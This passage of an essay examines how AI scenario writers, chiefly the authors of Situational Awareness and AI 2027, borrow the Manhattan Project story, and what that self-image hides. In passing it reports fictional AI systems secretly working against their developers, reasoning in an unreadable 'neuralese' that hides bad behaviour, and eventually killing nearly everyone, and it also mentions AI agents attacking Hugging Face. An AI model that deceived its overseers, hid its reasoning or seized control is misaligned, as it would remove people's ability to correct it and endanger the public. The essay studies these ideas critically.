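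None of these six is unique to the bomb. A thriller about a deadly virus could easily have all of them, so finding them in a scenario shows a resemblance but not its source.

### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner was one of the first members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The company fired him in spring 2024, according to the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay of about 165 pages. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by about 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. He used AGI to mean AI that could fully do the job of an AI researcher.

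The making of the atomic and hydrogen bombs comes up at least 23 times, in 15 passages, four epigraphs and four photographs. The count excludes general comparisons with nuclear weapons, such as the remark that putting AGI data centres abroad would be like storing "the literal nukes" there. The epigraph to the chapter on computing power is Niels Bohr's comment to Edward Teller that the Americans had succeeded by "turning the whole country into a factory". The chapter on security opens with a page of Rhodes's history, in which Szilard and his friends try to persuade Bohr to keep fission results secret. A chapter on government involvement has portraits of Oppenheimer and General Groves.

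Aschenbrenner uses this history to make several points. He cites Szilard's appeal to Fermi to keep the graphite measurements secret as a reason for AI labs to guard their research. He compares AGI to the atomic bomb and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb to explain why superintelligence would matter more. One atomic bomb did about as much damage as hundreds of bombers had done to Tokyo, and seven years later a hydrogen bomb was a thousand times more powerful than that. He also draws a lesson about character from how physicists reacted to the idea of a chain reaction. Einstein had not thought of it, but when Szilard explained it he was willing to sound the alarm and "wasn't afraid of sounding foolish", while Fermi and Bohr thought it more respectable to play the possibility down.

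Every story he tells about Szilard in these passages takes place between 1933 and 1941. In them, Szilard sees the danger early, asks for secrecy and loses patience with slow officials. The stories leave out Szilard's later petition asking Truman to hold back the bomb. One of the photographs shows Szilard with other Chicago scientists in December 1946, at a reunion for the fourth anniversary of the first controlled chain reaction. By then he had also campaigned against the May–Johnson bill, but the caption mentions only the anniversary.

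Aschenbrenner's argument relies most on the bomb in his chapter on government, *IV. The Project*. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will in some form be running the development of superintelligence. One precedent he uses is the Manhattan Project. Szilard saw the possibility of a bomb before others did, experimental results gradually convinced more scientists, and the government started the project once most of them believed it. He expects researchers, executives and officials to start taking AGI seriously in the same way, and someone in Washington to ask whether the country needs "an AGI Manhattan Project". His other precedent is March 2020, when American officials went from dismissing Covid to shutting down the country within weeks.

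*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* says Aschenbrenner is calling for the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history, which slightly overstates his position. He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with the labs agreeing "more-or-less 'voluntarily'" to merge. He also insists that he is mainly predicting this, not recommending it. But he calls the project the only sane option, so The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* is right that he both expects and wants it.

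Aschenbrenner's essay gives researchers two roles. At first they are the few hundred people who understand what is coming, and Aschenbrenner writes that he knows, or is one introduction away from, everyone who could plausibly run the government project. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) included the passage about the few hundred in its numbered summary, alongside his forecasts about money and espionage. Later the researchers become the project's staff. In a chapter that ends "See you in the desert, friends," a core team moves to a secure site, where it will be their duty "to serve the free world."

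The researchers in Aschenbrenner's scenario feel the burden of what they are doing, but they don't refuse to do it or petition against it. They would also soon have little bargaining power, a problem the physicists at Los Alamos never faced. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner writes that a chief executive who used superintelligence to overthrow the government would not need his employees' cooperation, because AI would have taken over most of their jobs.

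Aschenbrenner was himself the troubled insider with a memo. In a podcast interview that June, he said he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and shared it with board members, and that the company told him this was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that he was dismissed over the concerns he raised. His memo was about keeping secrets from China, which puts him closer to Szilard in 1940, when he urged physicists to keep fission research from Germany, than in 1945, when he petitioned against using the atomic bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender.

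### "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* (2025) with the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, none of whom had worked at a frontier lab. *AI 2027* explains that they started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next. They threw out the result and started over many times, then wrote a second, more hopeful ending.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that can speed up AI research. *AISN 51 AI Frontiers*, a newsletter summary, lists the stages: a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and then a superintelligent one, each accelerating the work more than the last. By early 2026, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 helps it improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind.

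The chapters on 2025 and early 2026 contain no reference to the Manhattan Project or anyone who worked on it. Kokotajlo and colleagues do write of "twin arms races", one against China and one against other American companies. Most scholars in Hatz's review agree that the competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the economy, and many prefer the term "technology race". Nuclear weapons come up later in the story as part of the existing military balance, when officials worry that AI could undermine deterrence.

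In the early chapters of AI 2027, the place most like Los Alamos is a site at the Tianwan nuclear power station in China. In mid-2026 the Chinese leader begins to nationalise AI research, and the best researchers gradually join a collective led by DeepCent. The government builds a huge data centre at Tianwan, with secure offices and housing to which the researchers will eventually move. AI 2027 doesn't compare the site to anything from the 1940s, so any comparison to Los Alamos is the reader's own.

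In the later chapters China steals one of OpenBrain's models. In September 2027 the company's researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the government puts officials on a committee that oversees the company. If the committee decides to keep using Agent-4, AI eventually kills nearly everyone. If it decides to slow down, people keep control, though a small group holds most of it.

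The employee who goes to the press is the clearest case of a troubled insider in either scenario, and he does far better than Szilard did with his petition. But Kokotajlo's own experience is a closer model than Szilard. He had left OpenAI the year before, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and helped to organise the "right to warn" letter, so he could easily have imagined such an employee without drawing on the events of 1945.

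By the summer of 2027 in the story, most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute much, and they watch the AI systems improve. *AI 2027* therefore agrees with Aschenbrenner that researchers lose their importance soon after the threshold. By the time the whistleblower leaks the memo, his colleagues have already handed over most of the work.

### Other plots

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up from Kokotajlo's group that apparently dates from early 2026, brings back OpenBrain. The group still assumes that AI will speed up AI research, but it gives OpenBrain serious American competitors instead of making one project dominant. The companies comply with the government's demands, yet each believes that slowing down would let a domestic rival win. OpenBrain and a company called NeuroMorph let their models think in "neuralese",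 an internal code that people can't read. A third company, Elaris Labs, tries this too but finds that it hides bad behaviour, and keeps its models' reasoning legible because it values its reputation for reliability. A firm makes the scenario's most careful decision to protect its brand, so the story doesn't need a troubled scientist to explain it.

Another 2026 scenario, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" by Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah, got much more attention on Wall Street. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when AI agents have replaced so many office workers that consumer spending has fallen and the trouble has spread to lenders and mortgages. The people who build the models barely appear in it, and there is no secret project, no race to a threshold and no insider whose conscience matters.

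Two long texts from 2025 describe the future without telling a story about particular people. In "Gradual Disempowerment", Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four co-authors argue that people could lose control without a sudden takeover. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and competition puts any institution that holds back at a disadvantage. In "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect its effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can make much use of it.

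| Feature | Situational Awareness | AI 2027 | Gradual Disempowerment | AI as Normal Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few insiders understand first | Yes: a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco | Yes: the best models are internal, so the public learns late | No: the change is spread across whole societies | No: effects appear slowly and in public |
| One leading project | Yes: the labs merge into a national one | Yes: OpenBrain, with rivals 3 to 9 months behind | No: countless organisations adopt AI | No: adoption matters more than who invents |
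| One rival state | Yes: mainly China | Yes: China, through DeepCent | No: competition presses on every state | No: no rival drives the argument |
| A threshold | Yes: AI automates AI research | Yes: AI automates AI research | Partly: no single moment, but the loss may become irreversible | No: change takes decades |
| The state takes over | Yes: a government project by 2027 or 2028 | Partly: China nationalises, while Washington oversees OpenBrain | No: governments also stop needing their citizens | No: the authors prefer ordinary regulation and resilience |
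| A conscience-stricken insider | Partly: researchers feel the burden but serve | Yes: a whistleblower leaks a memo | No: there are no individual characters | No: there are no individual characters |

### Where the shared plot could come from

The two scenarios by former OpenAI employees have nearly all the features, and the other two texts have almost none. Duvenaud had worked at Anthropic before he helped write "Gradual Disempowerment", so time in a lab doesn't always lead people to see themselves as atomic scientists and write this plot. Three other explanations each account for part of the difference.

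Scenario writers' technical beliefs explain much of what they emphasize. Aschenbrenner, for example, gets his threshold from a calculation. He supposes that by 2027 there will be tens of millions of AI chips, each costing about a dollar an hour to run. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, so the chips could produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. He guesses that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. The chips would therefore be equivalent to nearly 200 million researchers working day and night, or about 100 million if half the chips were set aside for experiments. He thinks they could make ten years of progress in algorithms in one year.

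None of this depends on Szilard, and the idea is older than any frontier lab. The epigraph to that chapter is the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 prediction that a machine able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". Anyone who accepts the calculation has reason to expect several of the other features. The first company to automate research pulls away from its competitors, so one project leads. It also gains more from using its best model privately than from selling it straight away, so insiders know things that the public doesn't. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe this gap in knowledge opening at OpenBrain, whose managers cite the model's dangerous ability to do research as a reason not to tell the public about it. A rival state can also steal the finished model, because it is a file.

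The calculation could be wrong. Aschenbrenner reports that his friend James Bradbury asked why tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to progress at the leading labs. Bradbury thinks they lack computing power for experiments, in which case adding millions of automated researchers might not help much. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on the wrong problems and don't know the labs' methods, and that automated researchers would choose their experiments better. Whether there is a threshold at all depends on which of them is right, and the history of the Manhattan Project can't settle that.

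Storytelling also explains some of what scenario writers emphasize. A reader can follow one company more easily than five, and a leaked memo moves a plot along. *AI 2027* says it uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and it places OpenBrain's competitors only three to nine months behind. It comes with separate numerical forecasts for several of its assumptions, including those about computing power and security, but none for the leaked memo, which suggests that the memo owes more to the needs of the story. *AI 2027* also notes that the hopeful ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point, which left less freedom than simply asking what would happen next.

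But the demands of a story can't fully explain the atomic plot. Citrini Research told a story without it, and Aschenbrenner used most of it in an essay with no invented characters.

Scenario writers also drew on events at the labs. Aschenbrenner says he almost never favours heavy government involvement in technology, and made an exception for AGI only when he joined an AI lab. He complains that employees talked about secrets at parties and that outsiders could read them through the office windows. He also cites the American indictment of a Google employee for stealing AI files, and says that special arrangements for governing the labs "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently a reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. Kokotajlo also quarrelled with OpenAI. Both men could have drawn on their own experience when writing about weak security,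 powerful executives and worried employees.

### What would separate the explanations

Drafts and interviews would be the best evidence of whether the self-image shaped a scenario. If an author said he added a whistleblower after reading about Szilard, that would settle the question for that scene. Without such evidence, we could compare what the same person wrote before and after working in a lab. This is rarely possible, but Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, before he joined OpenAI. "What 2026 Looks Like" describes chatbots and propaganda year by year and has no dominant company or whistleblower. That fits the idea that his time at OpenAI changed what he wrote about. But the comparison is weak because the earlier story stops before AI takes over AI research, which is the most important period to compare.

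A better test would compare writers who all expect AI to automate AI research soon, only some of whom see themselves as heirs to the physicists. If both groups produced the same plot, the self-image would have little influence on it. Nobody seems to have run this comparison. Existing texts can't replace it, because "Gradual Disempowerment" and "AI as Normal Technology" reject or set aside the sudden threshold as well as the atomic plot. The follow-up about competing companies comes closest. It keeps the technical assumption but drops the single leading project, which shows that including such a project, at least, is a choice.

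There is direct evidence that Aschenbrenner borrowed from the physicists' story, since he cites Rhodes's book by page number and names them as possible predecessors. Most of his forecast would survive without any reference to the bomb, because he would still have the calculation, the fear of Chinese espionage and the example of Covid. But he would lose much of his case for the kind of government takeover he expects, and nearly all of his picture of the researchers as people who see what is coming before others do, keep it secret and then serve their country when called.

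The evidence for *AI 2027* is much thinner. It has the features, but the authors' beliefs about automated research and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI are enough to explain them. The whistleblower may remind a reader of Szilard, but so far no evidence shows that the authors intended the resemblance.

### In defence of the scenario writers

Some of what the scenario writers described has since happened, and the fit is close enough that it isn't fair to put their plots down to vanity. *Pacing the Frontier* said in July 2026 that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. Anthropic had by then withheld its Mythos model from general release, which created the kind of gap between internal and public models that *AI 2027* describes. Aschenbrenner expected the first frightening demonstrations to be something like AI helping amateurs make biological weapons or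 breaking into critical systems on its own, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, Coxon did roughly what the fictional whistleblower does, although he signed his name and had no secret memo.

Aschenbrenner's predictions about the state draw most heavily on the Manhattan Project, and so far they have been the least accurate part of his forecast. He thought that by 2026 or 2027 Washington would be frightened and moving towards a national project. But the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its model removed, and the White House was preparing voluntary reviews. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google remain competitors. His deadline of 2027 or 2028 has not passed, so he may yet be right.

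Scenario writers can also defend their choice of characters on practical grounds. Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures", which is possible only where somebody has a decision to make. A lab employee who reads about the oversight committee can ask who would sit on it and what evidence it would see. "Gradual Disempowerment" may describe a more likely danger, but it gives that employee much less to do. *AI 2027* also denies any attempt to bring about what it predicts, and expresses the hope that it "does not come to pass".

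This defence works best for decisions made before the threshold. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both expect AI to replace the researchers soon afterwards, and employees can't threaten to withhold work the company no longer needs. If that forecast is right, the insiders have the most influence in the years when the danger is hardest to prove, and their scenarios are a reasonable place to rehearse how to use that influence.

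## What the self-image hides

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* give nearly all the important roles to researchers, executives and officials. Critics think the atomic-scientist self-image is similarly narrow about who matters, and that it makes an AI company look too much like a wartime laboratory. Some of these faults are inherent in the comparison, but others come from telling only part of what happened in the 1940s and could be reduced by telling more of it.

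### Companies and their investors

The physicists at Los Alamos worked for a state at war. In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that political economy separates AI from the Manhattan Project. He sees no "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" today, only greed, junk bonds and improvised finance. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, a Financial Times article that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, Tooze (2026) traces AI back to search engines and advertising algorithms. Technology companies first funded AI with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race became more expensive.

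Tooze (2026), in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, cites the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that investment in data centres and related infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of American output a year. The Manhattan Project cost less than 1 percent of one year's output, so the AI build-out is roughly thirty times as big relative to the economy. Tooze quotes Esteban Actis, who wrote that the government could have stopped the Manhattan Project in 1942 with no noticeable effect on the American economy, but that stopping the AI boom in 2026 would bring the economy down. That prediction may be too gloomy, but the prospect of even a moderate slump would give people a reason to keep going that nobody at Los Alamos had.

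One reply is that companies made money from nuclear weapons too. Tooze himself cites a Brookings study that put US spending on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1990s dollars. Much of it went to private contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed so that the money would keep coming. But most of this happened after 1945, in years that people who identify with Szilard tend to skip. During the war, Du Pont built the Hanford reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, because it did not want to be accused of profiting from the bomb. Szilard did bargain with the army over his patents, and settled for about $15,000 in 1943.

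The comparison itself can hide financial motives. A lab employee could compare his reasons for staying with those that Rotblat's colleagues gave for staying at Los Alamos, and never consider how a pause would affect the value of his shares. The blog post *AI researchers' challenges* also suggests that individual motives may matter less than they did in the 1940s, because companies have invested so much in AI that the work will continue until it succeeds or fails.

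AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, objects that comparing the companies' work to the Manhattan Project makes anyone who wants to restrain them seem to be obstructing national security. Torenberg, who wants the state to have the upper hand over Anthropic, thinks it is deeply confused to go to war to keep nuclear weapons from Iran and then treat the next superweapon as "an ordinary issue of private property". AI Now wants tighter limits on all the companies and Torenberg wants fewer limits on the Pentagon, but they both object to a company having the prestige of a wartime project while keeping the freedom of a private owner.

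### The decision to release a model

In 1945 officials made the final decision, but the head of a frontier lab makes it himself. Gibbons therefore compares him with the American president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. She notes that members of Congress have introduced bills to stop one person from ordering the first use of nuclear weapons, that polls find most Americans uncomfortable with the present rule, and that some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. She finds the nuclear analogy helpful here because it draws attention to how much depends on a few individuals. The president is a better comparison for a lab executive than Szilard, because it would make him consider who else should agree before he acts, and not just whether the government is listening to him.

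The scientists arguably decided more than they like to remember. Klare (2025), writing in The Nation, blames the leaders of Los Alamos for making the attacks on Japan possible by choosing to speed up work on the bomb after Germany surrendered. He is right that they had a choice about how fast to work, and Oppenheimer also helped to reject a demonstration of the bomb. Truman's government still gave the order. But if Klare is even partly right, "the officials decided" was a poor excuse for the scientists in 1945, and it is a worse one for AI researchers because their own managers make the decisions.

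Gibbons may also make the decision look more solitary than it is. According to PC Gamer's summary of a Wired report, nuclear experts describe a launch as the result of "a hundred little decisions, all of them made by humans". A model release is probably similar, since different people choose the safety tests, interpret the results and sign off on security. Many lab employees who could never stop a release alone are still responsible for one of these smaller decisions. A physicist in Chicago had no comparable responsibility, because the army did not need his approval to load the aircraft.

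### A bomb and a model

Releasing an AI model is unlike the Trinity test, which had a date, a place and an unmistakable result. Once a model is public, millions of people use it for purposes its makers didn't foresee, competitors imitate it, and a better version comes out a few months later. Gibbons quotes two experts who conclude in Foreign Affairs that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of something so widely usable and so easy to improve. One nuclear expert said he did not know "what it means to have a Manhattan Project for AI", a remark that PC Gamer put in its headline.

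AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that AI has many uses and no equivalent of plutonium. The article also describes how somebody raised with Demis Hassabis the example of Oppenheimer, who was haunted by what he had made. Hassabis didn't explicitly accept the comparison. Although the question was about him, he answered with a recommendation for governments, an international institution like the IAEA.

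A 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* accepts that nuclear history has some lessons for reducing the risks of AI, but stresses how much AI differs from nuclear weapons. It quotes Elon Musk's claim that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. That ranking is hard to interpret because it compares a weapon with software that has many uses.

Each copy of the atomic bomb needed reactors or separation plants, whereas anyone with enough computing power can download an open AI model and alter it. People who defend the comparison can still say that bombs also changed quickly and that others copied them, as the Soviet Union did. Models can also be easier to control than bombs, though this difference gets less attention. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct or withdraw it after release, which nobody could do with the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

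Casting themselves as atomic scientists affects how researchers think about their own duty. The 1945 story has one deadline, with dissent before it and regret after it. A researcher who waits for a deadline like that may never see it, because each release is only somewhat more capable than the last and no single one looks like the Trinity test. Policymakers may be able to learn from such differences, as Hatz argues, but the differences make the comparison misleading for an employee deciding when to object, and knowing more about 1945 won't change that.

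*Today's AI Threat*, an article published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would darken the sky, harvests would fail, and people far from any explosion would starve over months and years. The article warns that treating AI as a sudden strike encourages the "all-or-nothing thinking" that made the arms race more dangerous. The comparison to nuclear winter suits harm that builds up slowly through systems people depend on. It fits less well if AI soon automates AI research, because change could then be very fast.

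### The bombed, the miners and the data workers

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Tooze observes that people speak much more of the Manhattan Project than of the two cities, which hardly appear in Nolan's film. Tina Cordova, who leads a group of New Mexicans from the area downwind of the Trinity site, criticised the film in 2023 for leaving out her community as well. The army did not warn people living nearby before the test. In 1990 Congress created a compensation programme that covered people downwind of the later tests in Nevada, but did not add those in New Mexico until 2025.

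Most of the Manhattan Project's uranium came from a mine in the Belgian Congo, where Congolese workers sorted the ore by hand. After the war, Navajo miners dug uranium for American weapons in badly ventilated mines, and many of them died of lung cancer. At Oak Ridge, young women fresh from high school ran the machines that separated uranium without knowing what the machines were for. Splice Today's *Digital Death* (2026) says the biggest misconception about the project is that it was a race to design a bomb, when the designs were simple and even crude. This is unfair to the plutonium bomb, which was difficult enough to need a test, but most of the project's money and people were in the factories.

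Some of this is in the books that lab staff read. Rhodes quotes survivors of the bombings at length, and the guilt that AI researchers borrow from Oppenheimer is about those people. So the omission comes partly from selective reading. It also goes back to the atomic scientists, since the Franck committee argued mainly about trust between governments.

AI has so far had no counterpart to the people bombed at Hiroshima, but it does have counterparts to the miners and plant workers. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's contractor paid workers in Kenya less than two dollars an hour to read and label descriptions of murder and child abuse, to help train ChatGPT to avoid such content. A researcher who sees himself as Oppenheimer can feel responsible for billions of people who might die in a future catastrophe and give no thought to a worker in Nairobi. The future deaths would be far worse, but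 his employer could improve the workers' pay and conditions this year, without needing a treaty or waiting for China.

The self-image also gives the public a passive role. Manhattan Project veterans founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945. Its report *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes the federation's creed that scientists, engineers and "other technically trained people" have an ethical obligation to see that their work is put to good use. The creed is admirable, but it assigns duties only to experts and treats everyone else as beneficiaries. Rabinowitch, too, thought of the public as people to educate. Users of AI and workers who lose their jobs to it may want more than an explanation, such as a vote, compensation or the right to refuse.

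They are more likely to get those things from national governments than from a new international agency. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode on why AI's leading figures so often compare AI to the bomb, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing both technologies at home is the harder and more urgent task. The New Mexican families' long wait for compensation supports this argument, because no arms control treaty would have helped them.

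### A story with a bearable ending

Tooze complains more broadly that people facing uncertainty reach for historical analogies and end up with a story whose conclusion is reassuring, though usually unstated. Fascism was defeated, and the nuclear arms race "was managed". He asks whether people would use these comparisons so lightly if they ended in nightmares. He accepts that a consoling story can rally people for a fight they might win, but he worries that it leads them to underestimate how new their situation is.

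In the Financial Times article, Tooze adds that the Manhattan Project is the wrong part of nuclear history for anyone who fears extinction. The first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation. That danger came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, and he thinks Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* chronicles it best. In the film, a rogue American general starts a nuclear war and sets off an automatic Soviet doomsday machine. Tooze finds today's situation even more absurd, writing that not even Kubrick would have thought of a headline about missile makers confronting Wall Street over nuclear safety.

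People who work on nuclear weapons would not call their subject comforting. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the danger of nuclear war remains and that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals, partly with smaller weapons for regional wars. Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, writes that the taboo on using nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty survive, but that the treaty's review conference failed to reach agreement in spring 2026, for the third time running, and that the system has few tools for dealing with AI. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* concludes that humanity has only "narrowly survived the nuclear age" so far.

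The arms race can therefore reassure only people who stop the story early or know little of it. Researchers who compare themselves to the atomic scientists usually mean to frighten their listeners, and no one who reads about Arkhipov and Petrov will be reassured. Blaming careless users is a good defence against most of what Tooze says.

This defence doesn't fully answer his complaint. In the usual version of the story, the physicists would keep their dignity even if the nuclear age ended badly. Tooze notes that grave, serious men like Oppenheimer embodied the moral dilemmas of the bomb. A researcher who borrows that image is already a tragic figure, whatever happens next, and has less reason to ask whether he might be a minor one, or simply wrong. Rotblat was harder on himself and his colleagues. In a passage that Common Dreams quotes, he called the nuclear age "the creation of scientists",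 said that "an army of Dr. Strangeloves" had nurtured it, and wrote that scientists had a great deal to answer for. Few people who cite the atomic scientists as models seem to have this criticism in mind.

### Warnings as advertising

When the pause letter came out in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of the industry replied that it fed AI hype by dwelling on imaginary powerful minds rather than on harm companies were already doing. That October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's main AI research team, accused large companies of stoking fears of extinction to get regulation that would hurt their competitors. Tooze reports that in 2026 people suspected the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic of spreading panic to protect a fragile monopoly as soon as they called for the world to pace AI.

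AI executives who warn about their technology face two separate accusations. One is that the warning impresses customers and investors, and the other is that it brings in rules only large firms can afford to follow. Nobody could have accused Szilard of either, so an executive who compares himself to Szilard also implies, perhaps without meaning to, that he has no commercial interest in his warning.

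The obvious test of a warning is whether its author risks or gives up anything to make it. Daniel Kokotajlo risked shares worth about $1.7 million when he refused OpenAI's agreement not to criticise it, although the company later let him keep them. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. Neither man still had a product to promote, so marketing can't explain their warnings. It also doesn't easily explain the anonymous signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, which could not have brought the signers any fame.

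Companies are harder to judge. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model, it lost sales but also publicized that it had a model too dangerous to sell. When it refused to drop its limits on military use, the Pentagon blacklisted it, but it also won a great deal of admiration. The company's warnings can raise its share price even if they are honest, so outsiders, and perhaps the company itself, can't easily separate the sacrifice from the publicity.

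Sacrifice also shows only that somebody is sincere, and Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, was sincere. *AI researchers' challenges* gives listeners a more useful test. Its biggest criticism of the AI safety field is that the field does not name the specific measurements that would worry its researchers, and it calls on any lab that settles on such measurements to publish them. A warning that specifies which result would lead the company to stop, and what it would then do, makes a poor advertisement, because outsiders can later check whether the company kept its word.

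The self-image works well in a sales pitch, though it is not one itself. Most people know that the physicists were telling the truth about the bomb, so comparing AI researchers to them makes a company's claims seem more credible before anyone has looked at the evidence.

### Asilomar, *Challenger* and Project Maven

Other scientists and engineers have faced some of the same choices. AI researchers sometimes mention these episodes, but none is as well known as the Manhattan Project, the subject of Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*.

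In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that someone might accidentally give a common bacterium the ability to cause cancer or resist antibiotics. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory practice up to sealed rooms and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. They continued to put off a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the plan into guidelines in 1976 and enforced them by threatening to withdraw funding. It relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than people had feared.

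AI researchers who compared themselves to the biologists at Asilomar would pay attention to research practice while the research is still going on. The biologists matched each precaution to a type of experiment and had a way of loosening the rules as evidence came in, and the Franck committee had neither. But the organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda, and almost nobody there represented the public. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, noticed the public's absence and suspended some of the research at Harvard and MIT until a panel of ordinary residents had studied it. The biologists' pause also cost little money, because they worked mostly at publicly funded universities and there was not yet much of an industry to object. They probably would not have agreed so easily with trillions of dollars at stake.

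The decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* is a closer parallel to a release decision. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching the next morning because cold might stiffen the rubber seals. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle broke apart soon after take-off, killing all seven people on board. Unlike atomic scientists trying to advise a president about the future of civilisation, these engineers worked for a private company with an important customer and a schedule to meet. The case raises practical questions about who can stop a launch, and whether engineers must prove that it is dangerous or managers must prove that it is safe.

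Project Maven is the precedent closest to the labs in time and place. The Pentagon set it up in 2017 to analyse drone footage with machine learning, and Google took on some of the work. After employees found out, more than 3,000 signed a letter in April 2018 telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

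The Google employees addressed their own employer, named one contract and got most of what they asked for within about two months, without needing a new treaty or a theory of superintelligence. An AI researcher who took them as a model would think less about warning the world and more about what his company needs from him and which of its contracts he is willing to work on.

The employees' gains did not last. The Pentagon found other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to work on weapons. *Silicon Valley Goes To War* (Fang, 2026) describes an industry that once promised convenience and now embraces the military-industrial complex. In 2018, companies were also competing hard for a small number of AI specialists, which gave the employees an advantage that may not last.
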